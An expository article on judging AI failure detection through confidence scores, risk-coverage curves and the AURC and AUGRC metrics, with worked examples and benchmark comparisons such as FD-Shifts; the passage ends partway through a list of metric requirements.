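# Failure detection and the risk-coverage curve: how to judge whether an AI system knows when it is likely to be wrong

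## Confidence scores, coverage and the risk-coverage curve

Failure detection is the task of separating an AI system's wrong answers from its right ones before anyone knows which are which. The usual method is to give each answer a confidence score, a number that ranks the answers from most to least trusted. High-scoring answers are used, while the system abstains on low-scoring ones, which are discarded or passed to a person or a slower method. This is useful wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and medical diagnosis is the standard example. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same arrangement in language models, where operators accept, review or regenerate an answer according to its confidence. The arrangement is meant to prevent what *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues,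 2022) calls silent failures, which are wrong answers that get through because their scores were high.

The risk-coverage curve is the standard way to show how well a score does this job. It plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted, at every possible cut-off.

### A model, a score and a threshold

Let $f$ be a model that returns an answer $f(x)$ to an input $x$, for instance the name of the animal in a photograph. A confidence score $\kappa(x)$ is any number that ought to be higher where the answer is more likely to be right. It may lie between 0 and 1, but it need not. The operator picks a threshold $\theta$, and the system accepts an answer whose score reaches the threshold and rejects the rest:

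$$g_\theta(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \kappa(x)\ge\theta,\qquad g_\theta(x)=0\ \text{ if }\ \kappa(x)<\theta .$$

Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone. Write $P$ for the population from which inputs $X$ and true answers $Y$ come, and $\ell$ for the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[g_\theta(X)],\qquad R(\theta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g_\theta(X)]}{\phi(\theta)} .$$

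With this loss, $R(\theta)$ is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. It is undefined at zero coverage because there are no accepted answers to average over.

In practice nobody has access to $P$, so researchers estimate both quantities on a test set of $n$ inputs with known answers $y_i$:

$$\hat\phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\theta(x_i),\qquad \hat R(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g_\theta(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\theta(x_i)} .$$

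There is a quicker way to the same numbers. Sort the test answers from most to least confident and let $e_j$ be 1 if the answer at place $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting the top $k$ answers gives coverage $k/n$ and selective risk

$$\hat R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j .$$

The curve consists of these points for $k=1,\dots,n$. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. Answers with equal scores are included or excluded together, so a score with many ties gives a curve with few points.

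Scores come from many places. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a step that turns raw outputs into positive numbers $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that sum to one, with one number for each possible class. These are the usual choices:

- Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the $p_k$, the number that belongs to the class the model picked.
- Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes; low entropy counts as high confidence.
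- Agreement between repeated samples is the share of a language model's answers to one prompt that coincide when the operator runs it several times.
- Stated confidence is a figure that a language model writes down when someone asks how sure it is.

The maximum softmax probability and the entropy can disagree about which of two answers deserves more trust. Softmax outputs of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have a higher maximum than outputs of (0.5, 0.5, 0), which indicates more confidence, but also a higher entropy, which indicates less. Dey and colleagues list other sources of confidence scores for language models, including probes (small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal states) and the likelihood of the answer's tokens.

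### From the reject option to the curve

The idea predates modern neural networks. Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of characters as a statistical decision problem, in which the designer assigns weights to errors, correct readings and *rejections*, where the machine declines to name the character. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule simply: reject whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold set by the relative weights of error and rejection. In its formulas, the error probability counts accepted errors over all inputs, so it cannot increase as the threshold rises. Selective risk can increase, because it divides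 by the number of accepted answers instead.

A plot much like the modern risk-coverage curve was in use by 1992. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a contest in which more than 25 organisations had their software read 58,646 handwritten digits and give a confidence score for each. They plotted the error rate among accepted digits against the share rejected, which is the risk-coverage curve read from right to left. Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits by eye and marked the ambiguous ones with a question mark, which counted as an error until rejected. Without rejection, Geist's error rate was almost the same as the best machine's (1.57% against 1.56%), but their curves were very different. Rejecting the question marks, 1.22% of the images, reduced Geist's error rate to 0.35%, while every machine's error rate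 was more than four times as high at the same rejection rate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. The trade-off runs from ordinary learning, with full coverage and whatever error remains, to what they call perfect learning, where the accepted answers are certain to contain no errors. A learner can achieve perfect learning trivially by rejecting every input, so they asked how much coverage it can keep. They proved that for some families of classifiers, even linear ones, perfect learning cannot guarantee positive coverage for every distribution of inputs.

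Chow's framing and the newer one lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of posing the problem: minimise total loss when each rejection carries a penalty, maximise coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk under a floor on coverage. It proves that the same kind of strategy solves all three. The classifier gives the best available prediction and rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss, with a random choice needed at most for inputs exactly at the threshold. Only the position of the threshold differs between the problems. A score that sorts inputs by expected loss therefore has enough information for all three.

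### A worked example: system A

Suppose system A answers ten questions. When its answers are sorted from most to least confident, the 3rd, 7th and 10th are wrong and the rest are right. In each row of the table, the threshold is lowered to accept one more answer. The two columns on the right are for other orderings of the same ten answers.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Answer just added | Selective risk, system A | Oracle ordering | Random ordering, on average |
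|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | wrong | 33% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | right | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | right | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 17% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 29% | 0% | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | right | 25% | 13% | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | right | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

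At full coverage the threshold rejects nothing, so the right end of the curve is the ordinary error rate, 3 in 10, however the same answers are ordered.

Between the ends, system A's curve moves up and down. An operator who cuts coverage from 70% to 60% removes the wrong answer at place 7, and selective risk falls from 29% to 17%. Cutting again, to 50%, removes a right answer and pushes selective risk back up to 20%. The arithmetic is general: removing the answer at place $k$ changes selective risk by

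$$\hat R_{k-1}-\hat R_k=\frac{\hat R_k-e_k}{k-1},$$

which is negative if that answer is wrong and positive if it is right, as long as the accepted set holds both kinds. Geist and Wilkinson derived the smooth version for large test sets. If $r$ is the rejection rate, $e(r)$ the error rate among accepted answers and $q(r)$ the probability that the next answer to go is wrong, then

$$e'(r)=\frac{e(r)-q(r)}{1-r}.$$

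Rejecting more answers lowers the error rate only while the rejected answers are wrong more often than the ones kept. In nearly all the digit readers of 1992, successive rounds of rejection removed fewer errors because fewer remained.

Curves from large test sets look smoother than system A's. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for a network that sorts small photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with maximum softmax probability as the score and 10,000 test images. Selective risk rises with coverage along the whole curve, reaching about 6% at half coverage and about 29% at full coverage. On CIFAR-10, an easier version with ten classes, a network in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) has an error rate of about 5% at full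 coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage, so withholding a fifth of its answers removes about nine tenths of its errors.

The left end of the curve needs more caution, even on a large test set. System A's perfect record at 20% coverage rests on two answers. If the first and third answers had swapped places, the curve would have started at 100%, fallen to 50% and then 33%, and continued unchanged from there. Even with 10,000 images, the point at 1% coverage rests on only 100. Confidence scores also don't always work best among the most confident answers. When Geifman and colleagues followed the CIFAR-100 network through training, the ordering of the most confident test images improved up to a point and then got worse, so the final version of the network was among the worst at ordering them. For the least confident images, the ordering kept improving until training ended.

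### The oracle and random orderings

The oracle ordering places every right answer above every wrong one. For system A's ten answers it keeps selective risk at zero up to 70% coverage, after which there are no right answers left to add and each new answer is an error. In general, a model with accuracy $a$ has the oracle curve

$$R^*(c)=0\ \text{ for }\ c\le a,\qquad R^*(c)=1-\frac{a}{c}\ \text{ for }\ c>a .$$

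For the CIFAR-100 network, the oracle's selective risk stays at zero up to 71% coverage. The gap between the oracle curve and the real one shows how many errors a better ordering of the same answers could have kept out. System A does badly by this standard at 70% coverage, with a selective risk of 29% compared with the oracle's zero. The two curves meet at 90% coverage because system A ranked a wrong answer lowest in confidence.

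The opposite reference is a random ordering. If the scores carry no information, the accepted answers are a random sample of all answers, and their expected error rate is 30% at every coverage. This is an average over all shuffles, and a single shuffle of ten answers would stray far from it. System A's curve is below the 30% line at most coverages but slightly above it at 30% coverage, where one error among three accepted answers gives an error rate of 33%.

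Nobody can build the oracle, because it uses the correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that it also ignores the possibility that an input's true label is partly random. A model that predicts fair coin flips is wrong half the time, and no score computed before the flip can separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They bound the gap to the oracle by a sum of terms: this irreducible noise, the limits of the model, errors in the ordering, random variation from a finite test set, and a remainder for such things as changed data. Only the ordering term comes directly from the score, so a large gap doesn't prove that the score is bad.

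A small gap doesn't prove that a system is good either. In the 1992 contest, one entrant's rejections looked far more efficient than anyone else's. Geist and Wilkinson found that the system had first labelled 90% of the images it rejected with an illegal character, so those images were certain to count as errors and rejecting them was certain to catch errors. System A could do the same by giving a deliberately wrong answer at place 9. Its ordering would improve, because its last two places would now hold only errors, but nobody would be better off, because its error rate at full coverage would rise to 40% and its selective risk at 80% coverage would still be 25%.

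### Ranking, calibration and unusual inputs

People who call a confidence score reliable may mean that it gives errors lower scores than correct answers (ranking), that its values match how often the model is right (calibration), or that it drops when an input is unlike the training data (outlier detection). A score can have one of these properties without the others. The risk-coverage curve depends on the score's ranking and the model's accuracy.

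A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other value. System A gets seven of its ten answers right, so if every answer had a confidence of 0.7, calibration would be perfect. But the score would be no help in separating right answers from wrong ones, and the risk-coverage curve would have only one point, at full coverage. Dey and colleagues describe a population of answers that all have confidence 0.8, of which 80% are right and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero even though the errors are entirely predictable from the question.

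Galil and colleagues give an example in which the model with worse calibration has better ranking. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. It is calibrated, and every investment made on its advice carries a 5% risk of error. The other is right only 40% of the time. It reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so it is poorly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly. An investor who ignores its predictions with confidence below 0.5 makes no mistakes.

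Dey and colleagues note that a strictly increasing change to the confidence score leaves the order of the answers, and therefore the risk-coverage curve, unchanged. Halving every score, for example, ruins calibration but doesn't affect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot accordingly expect little from order-preserving calibration, since only reordering the predictions would improve the curve. But Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a common calibration method that sharpens or flattens all of a network's softmax outputs by one shared constant, consistently improved ranking in classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The method can change the ranking because it acts on all the class outputs before anyone takes the maximum. For example, outputs of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) have a higher maximum than outputs of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Temperature scaling with a temperature of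 one half squares every entry and rescales each set to sum to one. The maxima become 0.51 and 0.63, so the order flips. How much this helps in practice is less settled, since temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments.

Calibration is still useful in its own right. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) consider a patient who has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, and a system judged on selective risk alone gets credit for it. But the doctor needs to know the 30% figure, because it might change the patient's care entirely.

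An outlier detector is right to raise an alarm when an input comes from outside the training data, whereas a failure detector is right to do so only when the model's answer is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. A meerkat is an outlier, and the classifier will get it wrong because neither label fits. An ape of a breed absent from the training data is arguably an outlier too, but the classifier may well label it correctly.

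Suppose an image classifier labels four photographs. Two are ordinary, and it gets one of them wrong. The other two show unfamiliar apes, and it gets both right. A confidence score that is high for the ordinary photographs and low for the unfamiliar ones detects outliers perfectly, but using it to reject half of the inputs raises the error rate among accepted answers from 25% to 50%. A score that is low only for the misclassified photograph detects failures perfectly but misses both outliers.

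Confusing the two tasks affects research because the same scores are used for both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that scoring functions from outlier detection can also be used to predict failures, but that most evaluations still treat the two problems separately. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several earlier comparisons in which methods tuned to detect outliers generally did poorly at detecting failures. When Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from these separate research fields, plain maximum softmax probability performed best overall. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also find problems in detecting outliers. Detectors based on a model's uncertainty mistake hard inputs for unusual ones, while those based on distance in the model's internal features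 mistake distant inputs for unusual ones.

### Five views on how to read the curve

Two risk-coverage curves are easy to compare if one lies below the other at every coverage, but they often cross. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the higher accuracy at full coverage and the smaller area under its curve, but the accuracy of its accepted answers never exceeds 95%, however many it rejects. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% at every coverage below 50%. Which classifier is better depends on what the reader wants from the curve, and researchers hold five views on that.

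Jaeger and colleagues want a single score that covers accuracy and confidence together, so they use the area under the risk-coverage curve. Others would count silent failures over all inputs, including rejected ones, because selective risk gives great weight to the few answers accepted at low coverage. Galil and colleagues prefer to measure ranking separately from accuracy when they compare models that differ in both. Others focus on a single threshold, because an operator will run the system at only one. They think that threshold should be tested and its error rate guaranteed. The oldest approach, Chow's, assigns a penalty to each error and each rejection and chooses the threshold with the lowest expected penalty.

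## The case for one score covering accuracy and confidence together

Jaeger and colleagues start from the premise that operators want fewer silent failures. This can be achieved with a classifier that makes fewer mistakes or a confidence score that catches more of them. Because a method can improve one of these and worsen the other, they compare methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which depends on both.

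### The area under the curve

Geifman and colleagues defined AURC as the average of the selective risks at all thresholds. For $n$ test answers without tied scores,

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat R_k ,$$

and lower is better. System A's ten selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 1/4, 2/9 and 3/10, so its AURC is 0.201. The oracle ordering of the same answers has seven zeros followed by 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives 0.065. A random ordering has an expected AURC of 0.30, the same as the error rate.

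The oracle's AURC is above zero because even a perfect ordering has to let the errors in as coverage approaches 100%. On a large test set with error rate $r$ it is approximately

$$r+(1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

or about 0.048 for the CIFAR-100 network that Geifman and colleagues plotted. Accuracy therefore sets a floor under AURC, and the ordering determines how far above the floor a system ends up. Franc and colleagues give another reading of the number: it is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

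Geifman and colleagues wanted to grade confidence scores rather than whole systems, so they subtracted the floor, which is the lowest AURC possible at a system's error rate, and reported the remainder as the excess AURC, or E-AURC (0.136 for system A). Jaeger and colleagues object that this turns AURC back into a measure of ranking alone. They keep the floor because a system with fewer errors has fewer silent failures to worry about.

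### Why ranking measures let each method set its own test

The usual alternative is the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. It measures how well the scores rank answers, not how many answers are wrong. This is a problem when a method changes the classifier, for example by training it differently. The changed classifier gets different answers wrong, so each method's confidence score is tested on a different set of errors.

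Small changes to system A are enough to produce the problem:

| Change to system A | Places of the wrong answers | Error rate | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 7, 10 | 30% | 0.67 | 0.201 |
| The wrong answer at place 7 drops to place 9 | 3, 9, 10 | 30% | 0.76 | 0.174 |
| The answer at place 7 becomes right | 3, 10 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.153 |
| The answer at place 9 becomes wrong | 3, 7, 9, 10 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.222 |

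In the second row, only the ranking improves, and both measures improve with it. In the third row, the system makes one fewer error and everything else stays the same, yet its failure AUROC gets worse because the removed error was easier to detect than the one at place 3. In the last row, an answer that was correct but already had low confidence becomes wrong, which gives the system the best failure AUROC in the table and the worst AURC.

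Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the same point with three methods that give identical confidence scores to the same pictures of apes and bears. Each method trains its own classifier, so the failure AUROCs still differ widely, and the method whose training caused extra errors gets the best one. Jaeger and colleagues add that another common measure, the average precision for finding errors, is typically highest early in training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes. Researchers could report accuracy next to the ranking measure, but they would then have to decide how much ranking performance to give up for a percentage point of accuracy.

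### ConfidNet against Monte Carlo dropout

The objection changes the assessment of at least one published method, ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They noticed that the maximum softmax probability tends to be high even for wrong answers, since it is by definition the largest output. The probability that the classifier gives to the *true* class separates wrong answers from right ones much better. If it is above 1/2, the answer must be right, and if it is below $1/K$, with $K$ classes, the answer must be wrong. Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so they trained a second network to predict this probability from the classifier's internal features. The classifier stays frozen, so its answers don't change.

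Corbière and colleagues included Monte Carlo dropout in their comparison with ConfidNet. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, runs every input through the network several times and averages the softmax outputs. The average supplies a confidence score, but it can also supply the answer, so the method may change the accuracy as well. Corbière and colleagues reported a slightly higher failure AUROC for ConfidNet on both CIFAR-10 (92.12% against 92.08%) and CIFAR-100 (86.28% against 86.09%).

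Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own networks and 50 passes per image, using the largest averaged softmax output as the dropout score:

| | CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | CIFAR-10, MC dropout | CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | CIFAR-100, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Failure AUROC | 94.2% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| AURC × 1000 | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |

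ConfidNet ranks its answers better than Monte Carlo dropout on both collections but has the worse AURC on both. On CIFAR-10 the differences are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-100 they are substantial. Monte Carlo dropout got about 200 more of the 9,000 test images right, which outweighed ConfidNet's advantage in finding errors. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also scored the two methods by AUGRC, an area measure that counts silent failures over all inputs. Monte Carlo dropout again did better on both collections, so the result doesn't depend on the details of AURC.

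### The FD-Shifts benchmark

The ConfidNet comparison is part of FD-Shifts, a benchmark in which Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research fields against each other. They used six image collections: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iWildCam (animals in front of automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour). Each classifier faced ordinary test images from the same source as its training data, and then images that differed in one of these ways:

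- *Corruption* means damage to the image. The CIFAR test images came with 15 types of damage at five strengths.
- *Sub-class shift* means familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as tissue from another hospital, animals at a new camera site or a breed that was absent from training.
- *New-class shift* means images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The new classes may be close to the old ones, as when a CIFAR-10 classifier meets CIFAR-100, or far from them, as when it meets house numbers.

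All images from new classes count as failures. The researchers left the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of these tests so that the result would reflect how well a score detects new classes.

They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, and nine on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The scores included the softmax maximum and entropy, with and without Monte Carlo dropout, and three that need special training: ConfidNet, DeepGamblers, and a method by DeVries and Taylor. DeepGamblers trains the classifier to hold back part of a bet when it is unsure, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains it to output a confidence value along with its answer. They also took the maximum logit, which is the largest raw output before the softmax step, from outlier detection, and, for the transformer only, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures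 how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data.

The table gives AURC × 1000 for six of the scores on convolutional networks.

| Test images | Softmax | MC dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers | DeVries and Taylor | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 | 87.8 |
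| BREEDS, ordinary | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 | 11.7 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 | 179 | 188 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 | 10.1 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 | 6.38 |
| CIFAR-10, corruption | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
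| CIFAR-100, corruption | 289 | 269 | 290 | 311 | 327 | 312 |

The main finding was that no method from the literature beat the plain softmax score across a realistic range of failure sources. The three specially trained scores had looked good in the papers that introduced them, and here they do slightly better than softmax on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but their results on other data are erratic. ConfidNet's AURC is half that of softmax on ordinary CAMELYON images but more than double on iWildCam. DeepGamblers has the best result in the table on ordinary CAMELYON images but does much worse than softmax when the tissue comes from another hospital.

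The finding is about consistency, and it depends on what counts as plain softmax. Jaeger and colleagues group Monte Carlo dropout with the softmax baselines because its score is still a softmax maximum. With convolutional networks, Monte Carlo dropout beat the single-pass softmax score on ordinary images from all six collections. But with the transformer, it did worse on CAMELYON images from another hospital, where its AURC was 304, against 62.5 for the single-pass score, and its accuracy was 60.5%, against 83.4%. Rounding in the softmax step can also erase differences between very confident answers, so the researchers computed the baseline at higher numerical precision than usual.

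Changes in the data affected AURC far more than the choice of confidence score did. With softmax on a convolutional network, AURC rose from 10.1 to 143 on CAMELYON. This means the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over all coverages, rose from about 1% to about 14%. Accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 73.9% and failure AUROC from 89.2% to 71.2%, so the classifier made more errors and its confidence became less useful for detecting them. On iWildCam, AURC rose only from 62.3 to 69.5, as accuracy fell by three points and failure AUROC went up slightly. AURC alone doesn't show whether accuracy, failure detection or both got worse, so anyone trying to repair a system would also need the separate figures.

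The outlier detectors were useful mainly for images far from anything in training. When a CIFAR-100 network was tested on photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection with other classes, the maximum logit had an AURC of 270 against 321 for softmax. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage disappears when the new classes resemble the old ones. Their transformer results are somewhat more favorable to the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AURC in three of the four tests with similar new classes, for example 219 against 238 for softmax when a CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10. But its AURC was higher on ordinary BREEDS images, at 4.71 against 1.89, and under sub-class shift, at 159 against 105. An operator would have to know that new classes were the main danger before choosing it.

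### Other benchmarks

FD-Shifts covers only image classifiers from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show which score is best for a language model. Its main finding has held up fairly well for image classifiers. When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated the benchmark using AUGRC, no method consistently beat plain softmax, although Monte Carlo dropout improved on it in most settings. This confirmation is limited because the two studies shared several researchers and nearly the same experimental set-up.

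More independent support comes from Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022). *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine scores on six medical collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retina photographs, and none consistently beat softmax. The paper used the ranking measures that Jaeger and colleagues reject, so the finding doesn't depend on who is right about AURC.

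In its review of earlier work, *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that simple scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons once the classifier is well trained. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports in its review that elaborate scores rarely do better, and cites a medical benchmark with changed data in which no single score was consistently best.

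*From Misclassifications to Outliers* questions whether one score should serve both purposes, and instead uses one score to reject outliers and another to reject doubtful answers among the rest, each with its own threshold. On OpenOOD, a benchmark for outlier detection, the second score helped clearly when the unusual images were far from the training data but only marginally when they were near. This is consistent with the FD-Shifts results. Some of the gain comes from the metric itself, though. At each level of coverage, the two-score version of AURC takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieved on the test data, whereas an operator has to choose the thresholds beforehand.

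### The objection that accuracy hides the quality of the score

Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately avoided risk-coverage curves because the curves depend on a model's accuracy as well as its confidence score. An ensemble, for example, averages the outputs of several separately trained networks and is usually more accurate than any one of them. Its curve may be lower even if its confidence score is no better at separating errors from correct answers, and a reader could wrongly credit the score for the improvement. In their experiments, ensembles of three networks raised accuracy on abdominal scans from 90.2% to 92.1%, but they didn't consistently improve failure detection across the six collections.

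FD-Shifts also reports that switching from the convolutional network to the transformer on SVHN lowered the softmax score's AURC from 4.85 to 4.02, even though failure AUROC fell from 92.9% to 90.2%. The improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 96.1% to 97.7%. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's gains to accuracy and describe its ranking as on par with that of the convolutional networks.

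They don't answer the ensemble example directly, but their study design suggests a reply. To compare confidence scores, they use the same network design and training procedure for all of them, except in a few cases where a method requires a change. This removes differences in accuracy that are unrelated to the score. The remaining differences come mostly from the method's own effect on the classifier, which they want to count because an error that never happens can't become a silent failure. Accuracy also affects failure AUROC, since a more accurate classifier may be left with the errors that are hardest to detect, as system A was when its seventh answer became right.

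The reply works for someone choosing a complete system. If an ensemble makes fewer errors at the coverage a hospital needs, the hospital benefits whether the improvement came from the answers or from the confidence scores. The reply works less well for a hospital that already has a classifier and can only add a confidence score to it. That hospital can't improve accuracy by retraining, so the useful comparison is between scores for the same fixed answers. Bernhardt and colleagues tried to approximate this comparison by using the same classifier for different scores wherever they could. The two groups therefore differ less in how they run experiments than in whether they think a method should get credit for improving the classifier.

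Jaeger and colleagues say that AURC weighs accuracy against ranking in a natural way, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. But the weights come from averaging over all coverages equally, and an operator who needs answers to 95% of inputs has little reason to care about the curve at 5% coverage. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses call for only part of the curve, or a single point on it. The weighting can also give the wrong result. Traub and colleagues, whose team included Jaeger, later found a pair of methods on CIFAR-10 for which AURC gave the better score to the one with both lower accuracy and poorer ranking.

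## The case for counting silent failures over all inputs

Traub and colleagues think the CIFAR-10 pair shows a general fault in AURC. They still want one number for accuracy and ranking together, but they would average generalized risk, instead of selective risk, over the thresholds.

### Generalized risk

Generalized risk is the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones:

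$$\hat R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g_\theta(x_i)=\hat\phi(\theta)\,\hat R(\theta).$$

At 40% coverage, system A has accepted four of ten answers, and one of the four is wrong. Its selective risk is 1/4 and its generalized risk is 1/10.

A patient given an accepted diagnosis cares about selective risk, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. A hospital planning for next month's scans may care more about generalized risk, the chance that the system will both misread an incoming scan and accept its own answer. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for a system whose threshold is already fixed, but they argue against averaging it over thresholds because it leaves out the cases that the system rejects.

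Generalized risk never falls as coverage grows, because each wrong answer raises it by $1/n$ and each right answer leaves it unchanged. The curve therefore rises from zero to the ordinary error rate without the early spikes of a risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues note that Malinin and Gales introduced an equivalent curve, the error-retention curve, in 2020.

At any single coverage, systems rank in the same order by selective risk and by generalized risk, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. The choice between them can change the ranking only when risk is averaged over coverages. Generalized risk means little without the coverage, because a system can reduce it to zero by rejecting every input.

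### The formula for AUGRC

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, or the rate of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It lies between 0 and 1/2, and lower is better. If every answer is simply right or wrong, it depends only on the accuracy, acc, and the failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{failure AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2 .$$

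To see why, draw two cases at random and use the confidence score of the second as the threshold for the first. Choosing the threshold this way is the same as choosing the coverage uniformly at random. AUGRC is therefore the probability that the first answer is wrong and has the higher confidence, which can happen in two ways:

- Both answers are wrong, with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$. The first has the higher confidence half of the time, which gives the second term of the formula.
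- The first answer is wrong and the second is right, with probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. The wrong one has the higher confidence with probability $1-\text{failure AUROC}$, which gives the first term.

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random cases, either both are failures or one is a failure and is ranked as more confident than the other, which is correct. But that probability is twice the AUGRC.

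The second term is the AUGRC of the oracle ordering, so no confidence score can remove it. The first term is the increase caused by imperfect ranking. For system A, with an accuracy of 0.7 and a failure AUROC of 0.667, the ranking term is 0.07 and the oracle term is 0.045, for an AUGRC of 0.115. A random ordering would have an AUGRC of 0.15, half the error rate.

This split helps to explain the comparison of ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout. Putting their CIFAR-100 results into the formula gives:

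| | ConfidNet | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking term | 0.0217 | 0.0231 |
| Oracle term | 0.0356 | 0.0300 |
| AUGRC | 0.0574 | 0.0531 |

Dropout loses 0.0014 through poorer ranking and gains 0.0056 through higher accuracy. AURC has no equally neat split.

AUGRC also weights accuracy against ranking. For system A, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by two points. As with AURC, this weighting is a by-product of averaging over all coverages.

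On very small test sets, the method of computing the area also matters. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.115 for system A. Averaging the ten values gives 0.13. This choice can change a comparison, as Kuboyama points out, but only between systems with different numbers of errors. With thousands of test cases, the difference between the two methods is negligible.

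### Five requirements for a metric

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that summarises a system over all thresholds:

- *Task alignment.* The metric depends on both the accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
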